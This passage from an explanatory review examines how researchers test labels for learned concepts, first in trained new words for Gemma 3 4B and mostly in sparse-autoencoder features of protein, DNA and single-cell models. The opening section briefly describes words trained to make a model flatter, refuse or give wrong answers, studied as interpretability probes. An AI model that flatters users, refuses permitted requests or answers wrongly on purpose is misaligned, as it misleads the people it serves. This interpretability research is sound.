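They added a new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the word stood for, and a response of that kind, such as a single sentence. The examples never defined the word.

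A model can easily invent a definition, so the team tests definitions with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in a prompt with the model's definition and measure how much the answers change. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the definition closes:

(result with the definition − ordinary result) ÷ (result in the training examples − ordinary result)

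Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The team asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, which closes 65% of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples. The same request also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not expect it to mean "brief".

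They tested seven concepts in this way. The table shows the share of the gap closed by the new word itself, by a long description and by the first synonym that the model gave:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
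| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words on average, but the synonyms are harder to interpret because training has to start each new word from an existing embedding. For short answers, the team started from "accurate". The model's synonyms for the trained word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, so it may have been describing the starting point more than what it had learned. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap, nearly as much as the 36% for "exact". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". Starting from several unrelated words would show which synonyms come from the training examples.

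Gemini wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. If those answers were short, Gemini could have written "give short answers" without Gemma having said so. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something like this happened with "like", where Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma used the word.

A high score also doesn't mean a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but its advice was to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies would count as wrong even if the training examples had contained ordinary factual errors. The score measures only whether the answers have the intended property, so a fuller test would also check whether they resemble the training examples in other ways.

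All seven concepts already had simple English descriptions. The team also trained a word for a concept that is harder to describe, answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. This suggests that a word can usefully refer to a property that is hard to explain, though the researchers had chosen this property themselves.

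AlphaZero can't describe its concepts, but people could still test descriptions of them by swapping one for another. One group of strong players could read a description of one concept, such as "improve your pieces while restricting your opponent's", and another group could read a description of a different concept. Neither group would see examples. If the first group then solved more puzzles based on the first concept, its description would have captured something that distinguishes that concept from the other.

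## Features named "stability" in protein models

Biologists routinely measure how stable a protein is, whereas no laboratory can measure a chess concept, so "stability" should be one of the easier labels to check. However, several simpler properties usually correlate with stability, and a model could be tracking any of them instead.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call the amino acids in a chain residues. Most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. A protein language model treats the chain as text. Its developers hide some residues in millions of natural sequences and train the model to predict them from the rest. ESM-2 is a widely used family of these models, with sizes from 8 million to 15 billion weights.

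Folding stability is how strongly a protein favours its folded shape over an unfolded chain. Biologists express it as an energy difference or as a melting temperature, at which about half of the molecules have unfolded. ESM-2's training data are protein sequences and include neither figure. But evolution tends to eliminate mutations that make a protein unfold, so the sequences contain indirect information about stability.

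### What else could pass for stability

At least four surface patterns could produce a convincing "stability" feature:

- **Conservation:** some positions keep the same residue in almost every related protein. Mutations there often make a protein unfold, but evolution also preserves residues that bind a target or drive a reaction, whether or not they help the protein fold.
- **Protein family:** related proteins share residues because they inherited them. If one branch of a family happens to be more stable, any residue typical of that branch will predict stability, even one that contributes nothing to it.
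- **Water-avoiding residues:** these tend to pack together in the interior of a protein, and the packing is a major source of stability.
- **Position in the chain:** the ends of a chain are often loose, so mutations there tend to do less harm than mutations in the middle.

Conservation is the most tempting substitute for stability because it predicts the effects of mutations so well. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 174 tools for predicting the effects of genetic mutations, 64% of which use conservation.

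Some of these mistakes would matter more than others. A feature that responds to water-avoiding residues in a protein's interior tracks one cause of stability, so the name "stability" would be only slightly too broad. A feature that responds to a protein family may not track any cause of stability, and could mislead anyone who used it to design a more stable protein.

### Melting temperatures of nanobodies

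In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) further trained the smallest ESM-2 model on the melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments from llamas, camels and their relatives. They used another 95 nanobodies to choose the training settings and 147 to test the result. The rank correlation between predicted and recorded temperatures was 0.780 (95% confidence interval 0.689 to 0.849), where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

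The team then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 10,240 features on the model's activations for 100,000 other nanobodies. They averaged each feature over the whole chain and fitted a linear formula that predicts melting temperature from the averages. The formula did as well as the model itself (0.787). A feature with a large positive weight in it counts as stabilising, and one with a large negative weight as destabilising. To interpret the ten strongest features of each kind, the team looked at which residues they fired on and where those residues sit in the folded protein. (The position numbers below come from a standard scheme that gives matching positions in different antibodies the same number.)

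| Feature | Rank | Fires strongly on | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6643 | 1st stabilising | Glutamate at position 51 | Hallmark residue of nanobodies |
| 8331 | 4th stabilising | Tyrosine at 104 | Packs the base of a flexible loop |
| 6399 | 8th stabilising | Cysteine at 23 | Half of a known disulfide bond |
| 5814 | 9th stabilising | Phenylalanine at 44 | Hallmark residue of nanobodies |
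| 7925 | 10th stabilising | Methionine at 41 | Fills a pocket in the water-avoiding core |
| 4597 | 1st destabilising | Exposed residues on the protein's surface | Surface not water-attracting enough |
| 2139 | 6th destabilising | Lysine at 87 | Unfavourable charges or disrupted hydrogen bonds |

Several of the other 13 features did not fire in any particular place, and the team found them difficult to interpret.

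An accurate prediction doesn't show that the model has learned anything about folding. In *Prediction of protein biophysical traits from limited data*, Ramon, Ni and colleagues (2025) assembled 640 nanobody melting temperatures and tested many ways of predicting them. One method used no protein language model and received only the name of the residue at each numbered position, yet it reached a rank correlation of 0.784. This suggests that residues and their positions are enough to predict melting temperature about this well. The two studies used different data and different tests, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better.

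The further training also added less than it seems. A linear formula fitted to the activations of the unaltered ESM-2 already gave a correlation of 0.695, and with an SAE trained on the same model the correlation was 0.739. Murakami and colleagues note that the strongest features of the unaltered model don't individually follow melting temperature, and suggest that it has no concepts specialised for stability. But together its features predict melting temperature nearly as well as the new ones, so much of the information must have been there already, spread over many features. Further training on melting temperatures would concentrate that information in a few, which makes it less surprising that the top features correlate with melting temperature afterwards.

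The data come from *NbBench* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2025), a benchmark compiled from several collections, and some of its melting temperatures are computed rather than measured. The benchmark grouped similar sequences before splitting them into training and test sets, yet some test nanobodies still share over 80% of their residues with a training one. Murakami's team checked whether the top 20 features fire in the same places in these nanobodies as in test nanobodies less similar to the training set, and mostly they do (an average correlation of 0.81). However, all nanobodies have much the same framework, so a feature for glutamate at position 51 would pass this check whether or not glutamate made a nanobody more stable.

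### Hallmark residues and a disulfide bond

The top feature is the one most likely to be a family marker. In an ordinary antibody, the part that corresponds to a nanobody is joined to a second chain, and four water-avoiding residues help hold them together. A nanobody has no second chain. According to the review *Nanobodies in biomedicine* (2026), it has mostly water-attracting residues at those four positions, which make it more soluble and contribute to its stability. Glutamate at position 51 is one of these hallmark residues, so it is a plausible cause of stability, but it also helps distinguish a typical nanobody from other antibodies.

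Laboratory results don't clearly support the first reading. *On the humanization of VHHs* (Fernández-Quintero, Guarnera and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced this glutamate and the residue next to it with the ones found in human antibodies. The nanobody became more stable, though probably less soluble. If glutamate raised the melting temperature, we would expect replacing it to make the nanobody less stable, unless the change to its neighbour more than made up for the loss.

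Soler, Medagli and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Humanizing Mutations*, studied a natural llama nanobody that is stable even though it has the human residues at all four hallmark positions. But when they put the human residues into another nanobody, along with other changes, all the protein they got was clumped. The effect of a hallmark residue evidently depends on the rest of the chain. None of these experiments changed the glutamate alone.

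*NbThermo* (Valdés-Tresanco, Valdés-Tresanco and colleagues, 2023), one source of the benchmark's data, also gives little support to simple rules about single residues. The team compared nanobodies that melt at 60°C or below with those that melt at 75°C or above. Outside the three variable loops, the most common residue differed between the groups at only four positions in llamas and two in camels, and even at those positions, both groups contained both residues. The team concluded that the loops must play an important part in stability. This coarse comparison could miss combinations of residues or small differences in how common they are. But most of the features Murakami's team could explain are outside the loops, so those features may leave out much of what makes one nanobody more stable than another.

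There is much better evidence that the disulfide bond, a chemical link between two cysteines, stabilizes nanobodies. *Enhancing Stability of Camelid and Shark Single Domain Antibodies* (Goldman, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that nanobodies melt at much lower temperatures when bacteria produce them in a part of the cell where the bond does not form. In one experiment, adding a second bond raised the melting temperature by about 10°C.

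The bond stabilises nanobodies, but this doesn't show that feature 6399 detects the bond. Nearly every nanobody has the cysteine at position 23, so that cysteine can't explain why one normal nanobody melts at 60°C and another at 75°C. The feature might vary in strength with the surrounding residues, or its weight might come from a few mutants without the cysteine. One could test the label by replacing the bond's other cysteine and leaving this one in place. The feature should then stop activating if it detects the bond, but not if it detects only the cysteine at position 23.

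### Nine simulated mutations

To check their explanations, Murakami and colleagues simulated nine mutations in three nanobodies. Their method, free energy perturbation, gradually turns one residue into another in a simulated protein and calculates how much the change helps or hinders folding. A negative energy means the mutation makes the nanobody more stable. They compared the results with the change in melting temperature that the SAE's linear formula predicts, where a positive number means greater stability.

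| Nanobody | Position | Mutation | Simulated energy change (kcal/mol) | Predicted temperature change (°C) | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq274 | 102 | Alanine → tyrosine | +2.11 | −0.75 | Yes |
| seq274 | 103 | Valine → tyrosine | +0.13 | −0.22 | Yes |
| seq274 | 104 | Phenylalanine → tyrosine | −1.65 | +0.58 | Yes |
| seq594 | 40 | Histidine → methionine | −7.69 | +0.80 | Yes |
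| seq594 | 41 | Histidine → methionine | −8.89 | +1.11 | Yes |
| seq594 | 42 | Glycine → methionine | −2.66 | +2.07 | Yes |
| seq1 | 141 | Glutamine → glycine | +0.66 | −2.18 | Yes |
| seq1 | 22 | Serine → alanine | −0.46 | −1.69 | No |
| seq1 | 23 | Cysteine → alanine | +1.40 | −17.57 | Yes |

The direction agrees in eight cases out of nine. If each case were a coin toss, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. Nine of them have exactly eight agreements and one has nine, so the probability of getting at least eight agreements by chance is 10/512, or about 2%.

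That overstates the evidence, because the nine cases are not independent. The mutations come from only three nanobodies, most are at neighbouring positions, and all three in seq594 are stabilising according to both methods. With hindsight, someone who guessed for each nanobody that its three mutations would all help or all harm could have matched the simulation in seven of the nine cases. Seq1 also has the highest melting temperature in the dataset, so "harmful" would have been a natural guess for any change to it.

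The two methods hardly agree on the size of each mutation's effect. If we rank the mutations from most harmful to most helpful, the correlation between the methods is 0.82, but this mostly reflects their agreement about direction. If we ignore direction and rank the mutations only by size, the correlation is 0.03. For example, the formula predicts a drop of 17.57°C from losing the cysteine, far more than for any other mutation, and a drop of only 0.75°C from putting a tyrosine at position 102. In the simulation, the tyrosine mutation does more harm than losing the cysteine.

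The simulation may be wrong here, since laboratory work shows that the disulfide bond matters a great deal. A gain of 8.89 kcal/mol from one mutation would also be extraordinary in a real protein. The simulations were short and started from predicted structures, so the energies are probably rough. A laboratory measurement would have settled the disagreement, but the study includes no new measurements.

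The simulations support the team's explanations in one respect. Of the three neighbouring positions tested for tyrosine, the most favourable was 104, where feature 8331 fires. Methionine likewise did best at 41, where feature 7925 fires. But the formula predicts a larger gain from methionine at 42 than at 41. It also adds up all the features, so its success or failure is weak evidence about any one of them. None of the nine mutations involves the glutamate at position 51, so the strongest feature was not tested.

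### Selecting stability features with measured mutations

A study of many different proteins comes closer to a fair test. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained MotifAE, an SAE with 40,960 features, on the activations of a larger ESM-2 model. They added a penalty that encourages each feature to activate similarly on nearby residues, because the working parts of a protein usually span several residues.

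In *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design*, Tsuboyama and colleagues (2023) measured how every possible single substitution affected the stability of 983 natural and artificially designed domains. A domain is a part of a protein that folds on its own. Hou and colleagues used 412 of these domains, 285 for selecting stability features and 127 for testing. Each test domain shared less than 30% of its residues with any domain used for selection.

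ESM-2 can score a mutation without any training on stability. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new residue's probability to the original's. If the model gives the original leucine a probability of 0.3 and aspartate 0.03, the score for replacing leucine with aspartate is ln(0.03/0.3) = −2.3, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Within each domain, the team ranked the mutations by this score and by measured stability. The median correlation between the two rankings across domains was 0.43.

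They then attached a switch to every MotifAE feature. Switching a feature off removes its contribution to the rebuilt activations, which changes the probabilities. In the example, they might become 0.5 and 0.005, and the score would drop to −4.6. They trained only the switches, to make the scores match measured stability as closely as possible, and 1,404 features stayed on. The median correlation rose to 0.61 for both the domains used in the selection and the test domains.

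The team compared mutations within one domain at a time, so differences in stability between protein families cannot explain the result. General conservation is also a poor explanation for the improvement, because ESM-2's ordinary score already reflects how strongly evolution favours a residue, and switching off most of the features made the ranking better.

A simple preference for water-avoiding residues remains a serious alternative explanation. The selected features fire more on residues buried inside the protein, and when the team strengthened them, the model proposed more water-avoiding residues at buried positions. Hou and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign that the features reflect the physics of folding, since such packing does hold proteins together. But a feature that encoded only the rule "prefer water-avoiding residues in the interior" would behave the same way. Fitting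 a score based only on burial and water avoidance to the same 285 domains could show how much of the 0.61 this rule explains.

The team also used the selected features to design more stable domains. They introduced one mutation in each of four rounds, choosing it with the features at normal, double or quadruple strength. Greater strength led to more designs that FoldX, a physics-based program, predicted to be stable. Ramon's team had found almost no correlation (0.033) between FoldX's stability estimates for 46 nanobodies and their melting temperatures, although they consider FoldX useful for judging single mutations.

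A bigger problem is that Hou's team analysed only designs that FoldX rated above a minimum stability, so some failures may be missing from the results. FoldX also needs a structure as input, and the structures came from a program built on ESM-2. Hou's team acknowledge that the designs still need laboratory testing.

### Conservation and the end of the chain

The evidence is weaker for single MotifAE features. For each of 177 experiments that had measured how mutations affect stability, activity, binding or growth, the team looked for the feature whose activity best matched how important each residue was. The median correlation was 0.41 overall and 0.38 for stability. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best feature for each experiment, although it considered only features that fired on at least 30% of a protein's residues.

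Hou and colleagues also concede that ordinary conservation scores match or outperform the best single feature. One feature, f8824, reached a median correlation of 0.36 across the experiments. "Important residue" or "conserved residue" would be a more natural name for such a feature than "stability". The team defends MotifAE by arguing that a conservation score doesn't show why evolution preserved a residue, while a selected group of features might. That is an advantage if the selected features do separate the reasons, but a single feature's match with a stability experiment isn't evidence that they do.

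A feature can also get a high AUROC for a motif just by tracking position in the chain. When the team compared MotifAE's features with a database of known motifs (short functional patterns), feature f27416 matched 17 of them, each with an AUROC above 0.9. All 17 lie at the same end of the protein. Suppose the last five residues of a 400-residue protein form a motif, and a feature fires equally on the last ten. It fires on all five motif residues and on only five of the other 395, so its AUROC is (390 + 2.5)/395 = 0.99.

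A better test is how well f27416 distinguishes proteins that have such a motif from those that don't. It fired in 96% of 320 proteins with a known motif at that end and in 39% of randomly chosen proteins, some of which may have uncatalogued motifs. Based only on whether the feature fires, the AUROC is (0.96 + 0.61)/2 = 0.785. So the feature doesn't simply mark the end of the chain, but naming it after any one of the 17 motifs would be a mistake.

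### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most informative test of "stability" against conservation would use residues that evolution preserves for their function but that don't help the protein fold. A conservation feature should score mutations there as harmful, but a stability feature should not. For example, in *Delicate balance among thermal stability, binding affinity, and conformational space*, Ikeuchi, Kuroda and colleagues (2021) found that one mutation raised a nanobody's melting temperature by 8.2°C but made it bind its target about ten times more weakly. Neither Murakami's team nor Hou's reports testing such residues separately. Hou's team already had experimental data on activity, binding and stability, so they could look for proteins where these measurements disagree and see which one the 1,404 features correlate with.

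Researchers can compare close relatives to rule out protein family as the explanation. Choosing only nanobodies isn't enough, because nanobodies have lineages of their own. Murakami and colleagues make this point about feature 2139, whose lysine goes with lower stability "in the sequence lineages where it appears". Comparing single mutants of the same nanobody is better, because the rest of the chain stays the same. Ramon's final predictor had a correlation of 0.843 with measured melting temperatures in a group of such mutants, although its training data included others from the same group. Murakami's nine mutations are also single changes to the same nanobody, but they lack stability measurements. The MotifAE study has both single mutations and stability measurements for hundreds of domains.

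Designed proteins without natural relatives provide another check, because a model can't have memorised their families. Hou's team ran this check and found that selecting features improved on ESM-2 more for domains with no relatives in its training data than for other domains. This is encouraging, but ESM-2 probably ranks mutations less accurately in such domains to begin with, which would leave more room for improvement.

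New laboratory measurements would be the most direct test of the nanobody features, and they are feasible. Ramon's team measured 129 nanobodies to enlarge their dataset. They also tested six that each differed from everything in the dataset by at least 30%. The three predicted to be stable melted within 1.7°C of the predicted temperatures. Cells failed to produce the three predicted to be unstable, which fits the prediction but meant the team couldn't measure their melting temperatures. Murakami's team could measure the mutations in their table in the same way, and add one that removes the glutamate at position 51.

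### Physics or family statistics?

Both studies build on ESM-2, so it matters what that model learned. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model had learned the physics of folding or had stored statistics about related proteins. Predictions based on ESM-2 were already known to be more accurate for proteins with more relatives in the training data. This is a sign of stored statistics, because physics doesn't depend on how many relatives a protein has.

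Zhang's team then tested 18 variants of natural proteins that lack a piece of a folded region. One is a form of human myoglobin without two of its spiral segments. Removing these segments exposes a water-avoiding patch that they normally cover, so the shortened chain would probably not keep its shape. But ESMFold, a program that predicts structures using ESM-2, predicted that the rest of the protein would stay almost exactly where it had been, typically within 0.81 ångströms (less than the width of an atom). The results for the other variants were broadly similar. AlphaFold2, which takes the sequences of related proteins as input, made similar predictions. Nobody has measured the true shapes of these variants, so the predictions are implausible but not proven wrong.

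In another experiment, the team hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch each other in the folded shape, then revealed more residues until ESM-2 predicted the contact. Revealing the residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing random ones. In one protein, the model missed the contact when the team revealed 13 extra residues on each side, but predicted it fully when they revealed 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 has stored which short sequence patterns tend to pair up, and can use the same patterns in different protein families.

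This could help explain why MotifAE's selected features work on unfamiliar domains. Many unrelated proteins contain similar short patterns, such as a spiral with water-avoiding residues along one side. A feature for such a pattern could help predict stability in a protein with no close relatives, even if the model had learned no general physics. However, Zhang's experiments were about shape, and a model that stores statistics about shape could still represent something useful about stability.

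Researchers agree less about whether these models represent how proteins are related. Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, found that the largest ESM-2 model recovers family trees to some extent without being trained to. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, found that existing models consistently fail to recover them. The nanobody features could be family markers in either case, because a model can learn that a few residues are typical of a more stable branch without representing the whole family tree.

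Another approach is to add physics to the training data. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) describes METL, a model trained first on simulations of protein physics and then on laboratory measurements. METL does especially well when few measurements are available, or when predicting the effects of mutations at positions those measurements don't cover. But models trained on evolutionary data remain highly competitive in many kinds of experiment.

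## Protein, genome and cell features checked against biological databases

Unlike stability, most properties have not been measured in the laboratory for hundreds of proteins, but biologists have spent decades recording what they know about proteins and genes in public databases. Researchers can check a feature's label by comparing the places where it fires with the places experts have marked. The same comparison can turn up possible discoveries. If a feature fires at 50 known binding sites and at one place with no entry, the model may have made an error, the database may be missing a known site, or the place may contain something nobody has described.

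### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a manually curated protein database. The concepts included binding sites, structural patterns and short motifs. They looked for matches in 25,000 proteins and tested those matches on another 25,000.

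Simon and Zou scored each match by F1, but adjusted how they counted recall. For example, one feature fires on two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain (part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA). Its precision was 1 on the 45 such domains in the test set. But each domain is hundreds of residues long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. This is fair for testing whether the feature picks out these domains, but it doesn't mean that the feature represents the whole domain. A more exact label would be "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases".

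In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept in both sets of proteins, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The gap is this wide largely because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The shares that passed were 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The difference in range is more impressive, as the features matched up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15.

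As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new features responded to a single amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. In Heap's random language models, similar features scored well on auto-interpretation. Matching against annotations is a harder test, because responding to one amino acid isn't enough to identify a binding site.

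Some evidence also suggests that the model uses its features. Three of them fire on every third residue in collagen-like proteins, where the amino acid glycine recurs at that interval. When Simon and Zou strengthened these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine three places later. Strengthening features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened.

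Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than a fifth of the features across all layers. To describe other features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 features, along with the proteins' database records and the feature's strength in each protein. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's peak strength in other proteins, and the median correlation with the real values was 0.72. But Claude also saw the test proteins' database records, so it could use a description such as "bacterial sugar-transferring enzymes" to predict well by matching words in those records. The test therefore favours features that follow existing categories. Predictions were less accurate for a feature that fires on a spiral structure, which occurs in many unrelated proteins and has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

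### Three proposed annotations

Simon and Zou then looked at proteins where a feature fired strongly but Swiss-Prot had no matching entry.

- Feature 939 fires on one position in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had the annotation except one, called B2GFH1. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein.
- Feature 436 fires on peptidase S1 domains, which cut other proteins. It also fired on a protein with no such domain in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro again lists one.
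- Feature 9046 fires next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the proteins shown had these sites marked, so Simon and Zou proposed the corresponding sites in others. They note that this needs further validation.

In the first two cases, the features led to annotations that were missing from Swiss-Prot but present in another source. This is good evidence for the labels, but it also means that neither case is a discovery. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, BLAST, the standard search for similar sequences, would likely have found the missing annotations anyway. Running BLAST on every such proposal and counting the ones it misses would show what the features add. We also can't estimate from three chosen examples how often an unexpected activation reflects a missing annotation rather than an error.

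### A feature for viral DNA

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a language model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one of the model's layers and looked for features that fire more in stretches of DNA containing a known concept than in others. Some phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, insert their DNA into the bacterium's own, where it is called a prophage. Feature 19746 fired on known prophages in the bacterium *E. coli*, including a degraded one.

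It also fired inside CRISPR arrays, which serve as a bacterium's immune memory. An array stores spacers, short pieces of DNA from past invaders, between copies of a repeated sequence. The feature might have fired there because Evo 2 had memorised the phages (viruses that infect bacteria) that the spacers came from. Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, and the feature still fired. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences.

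The control is evidence against memorisation, but it also shows that the feature can fire on DNA with no viral content. The feature also fired after the last repeat in the array, where another spacer might have been. It may therefore respond to places where viral DNA usually occurs. If so, the team's own term, "phage-associated", is a better label than "viral DNA". Moving real and scrambled spacers into an ordinary bacterial gene could test this. If the feature detects viral sequence, only the real spacers should activate it, though they may be too short to do so.

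The feature also fired in regions that geNomad, a program for finding viruses, had not marked as phage. These regions contained genes often found in prophages, such as genes for integrases, which insert DNA into a chromosome. But other mobile DNA also carries integrase genes, so these genes alone aren't enough to identify the regions as prophages.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, independently tested feature 19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. They scored detection by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636 after they smoothed its signal and removed small clusters, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad. That is fairly good for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. But while the feature fired cleanly on prophages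 in some genomes, in others it was noisy or fired mostly elsewhere, so *E. coli* was evidently a favourable example.

The same team examined 305 regions that overlapped no known prophage but that at least two of their tested models had flagged as phage. The models included several besides Evo 2, so the results are not about feature 19746 alone.

| Verdict after manual review | Regions |
|---|---|
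| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Other mobile or acquired DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

Only 7% were likely to be missing entries. Agreement between models helped, but it was not enough to identify phage reliably. Nine of the regions flagged by ten or more models were likely phage. (The paper counts 22 such regions, but its categories add up to 27.) Lindsey and colleagues argue that most of the 305 are real mobile DNA that resembles prophages. If so, the models were often responding to real mobile DNA, and the name "prophage" was too narrow.

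Matching features to annotations doesn't always work even this well. *Hidden State Genomics* (2026) tried it on another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, and found the results inconsistent from layer to layer.

### Genes that are active together

Annotations can also fit a feature for the wrong reason. Geneformer and scGPT are models trained on gene activity in tens of millions of single cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov then checked whether the 20 genes that most activated each feature shared more entries in five databases than expected by chance. They did for 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features. For example, one feature's top genes are all involved in cell division.

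The paper calls 99.8% of the Geneformer features "novel", meaning that their directions are not close to any of the 50 main directions in the layer's activations. This definition does not involve biology. Such a high percentage was almost inevitable because the features in a layer are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each main direction can be close to only about two features, so the 50 together can be close to only about 100 of the layer's 4,608.

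Genes that work together are usually active in the same cells, so a model can group them without representing which gene controls which. Suppose gene A switches on B and C, while D is active in the same cells for another reason. A feature for "genes active together" would respond to all four. But shutting down A should make B and C less active without affecting D, so a model that represented control would have to distinguish B and C from D.

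Kendiukhov tested this with existing laboratory data in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. Of the 100 genes tested, 92 changed at least one Geneformer feature when turned down. Forty-eight of the 100 produce transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. Kendiukhov checked whether the features that changed were associated with the genes each transcription factor is known to control, and found that they were for only three of the 48.

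The first SAE had learned from only one kind of cell, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time five transcription factors passed, up from three, but none of the five had passed the first test. That looks more like chance than a sign that the model had partly learned gene regulation.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. This is plausible but not established, because the database of controlled genes covers only a fraction of the true relationships, and the test used only 20 altered cells for each gene. On average, fewer than three features changed per gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets. Running the same test on the raw gene activity would help, because if the known targets don't stand out there either, no model could have passed.

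A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Kendiukhov removed features and recorded how later features changed. Predictions based on these effects got the direction of change right for 56.4% of the genes in the laboratory data, not much better than chance.

None of this makes the original labels useless. When Kendiukhov removed 50 Geneformer features one at a time, the model's predictions changed a median of 2.36 times as much for genes in the labelled group as for other genes. "Cell division genes" can therefore be a good description of what a feature responds to and affects. "The cell division programme" would suggest knowledge of how the genes control one another, for which there is little evidence. (The same experiment on scGPT showed no such preference, but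 it had to give every gene the same activity, so it was a poor test.)

### Labels as predictions

All these comparisons depend on how closely an annotation must fit to count as a match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) make this standard explicit in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* by turning each label into a prediction that could fail. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

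The first test checked whether each feature responded to anything consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw four stretches of protein that activated the feature and one that belonged to another feature, and had to find the odd one out. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, when chance is 20%, and 17 of 141 features passed. But Claude was mostly comparing amino acids. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted did slightly better than Claude overall, and 16 of the 17 features also passed under that rule. When the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, Claude was right only 15% of the time.

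Claude wrote a label for each feature in a separate request. Jedryszek and Crook split each label into two claims, one about the amino acid and one about its surroundings. If the second claim is true for "histidine or cysteine that binds zinc", the histidines and cysteines on which the feature fires should be at annotated zinc sites more often than histidines and cysteines in general. Comparing them with all residues would make the label look far too good, because zinc sites consist largely of those two amino acids.

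All 17 claims about amino acids held. Of the 16 claims about surroundings that they could test, 11 held, meaning that the whole confidence interval was above the background rate. These are some of the results:

| Label | Activations in the named surroundings | Compared with the same amino acids in general | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif of kinases | 53% | 114 times | Holds |
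| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 70% | 13 times | Holds |
| Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 17% | 20 times | Holds |
| Glycine in loops | 68% | 1.13 times | Holds |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 29% | 0.94 times | Fails |

The HRD motif is a run of three amino acids in the working part of kinases, a large family of enzymes. The data contained about 4,900 histidines, and 23 of them (0.47%) were in this motif. The feature fired on 17 histidines, nine of which (53%) were in the motif. That is more than 100 times the rate among all histidines, but a reader who took the label literally would be wrong about the other eight and would not expect the feature to miss 14 of the 23 in the motif.

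"Holds" is therefore an easy standard to meet. The loops label passes even though 68% of the glycines that activate the feature are in loops, compared with 60% of all glycines. The third row is the most interesting for discovery, because 83% of the activations are at places with no annotated site. Some of those may be unrecorded binding sites, but the feature may also respond to something broader, and the database can't distinguish the two.

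Claude had seen Swiss-Prot annotations for some of the proteins when it wrote the labels, but removing those proteins from the test changed no verdict. Two of the five failures are inconclusive because they rest on only four and seven activations in the named surroundings.

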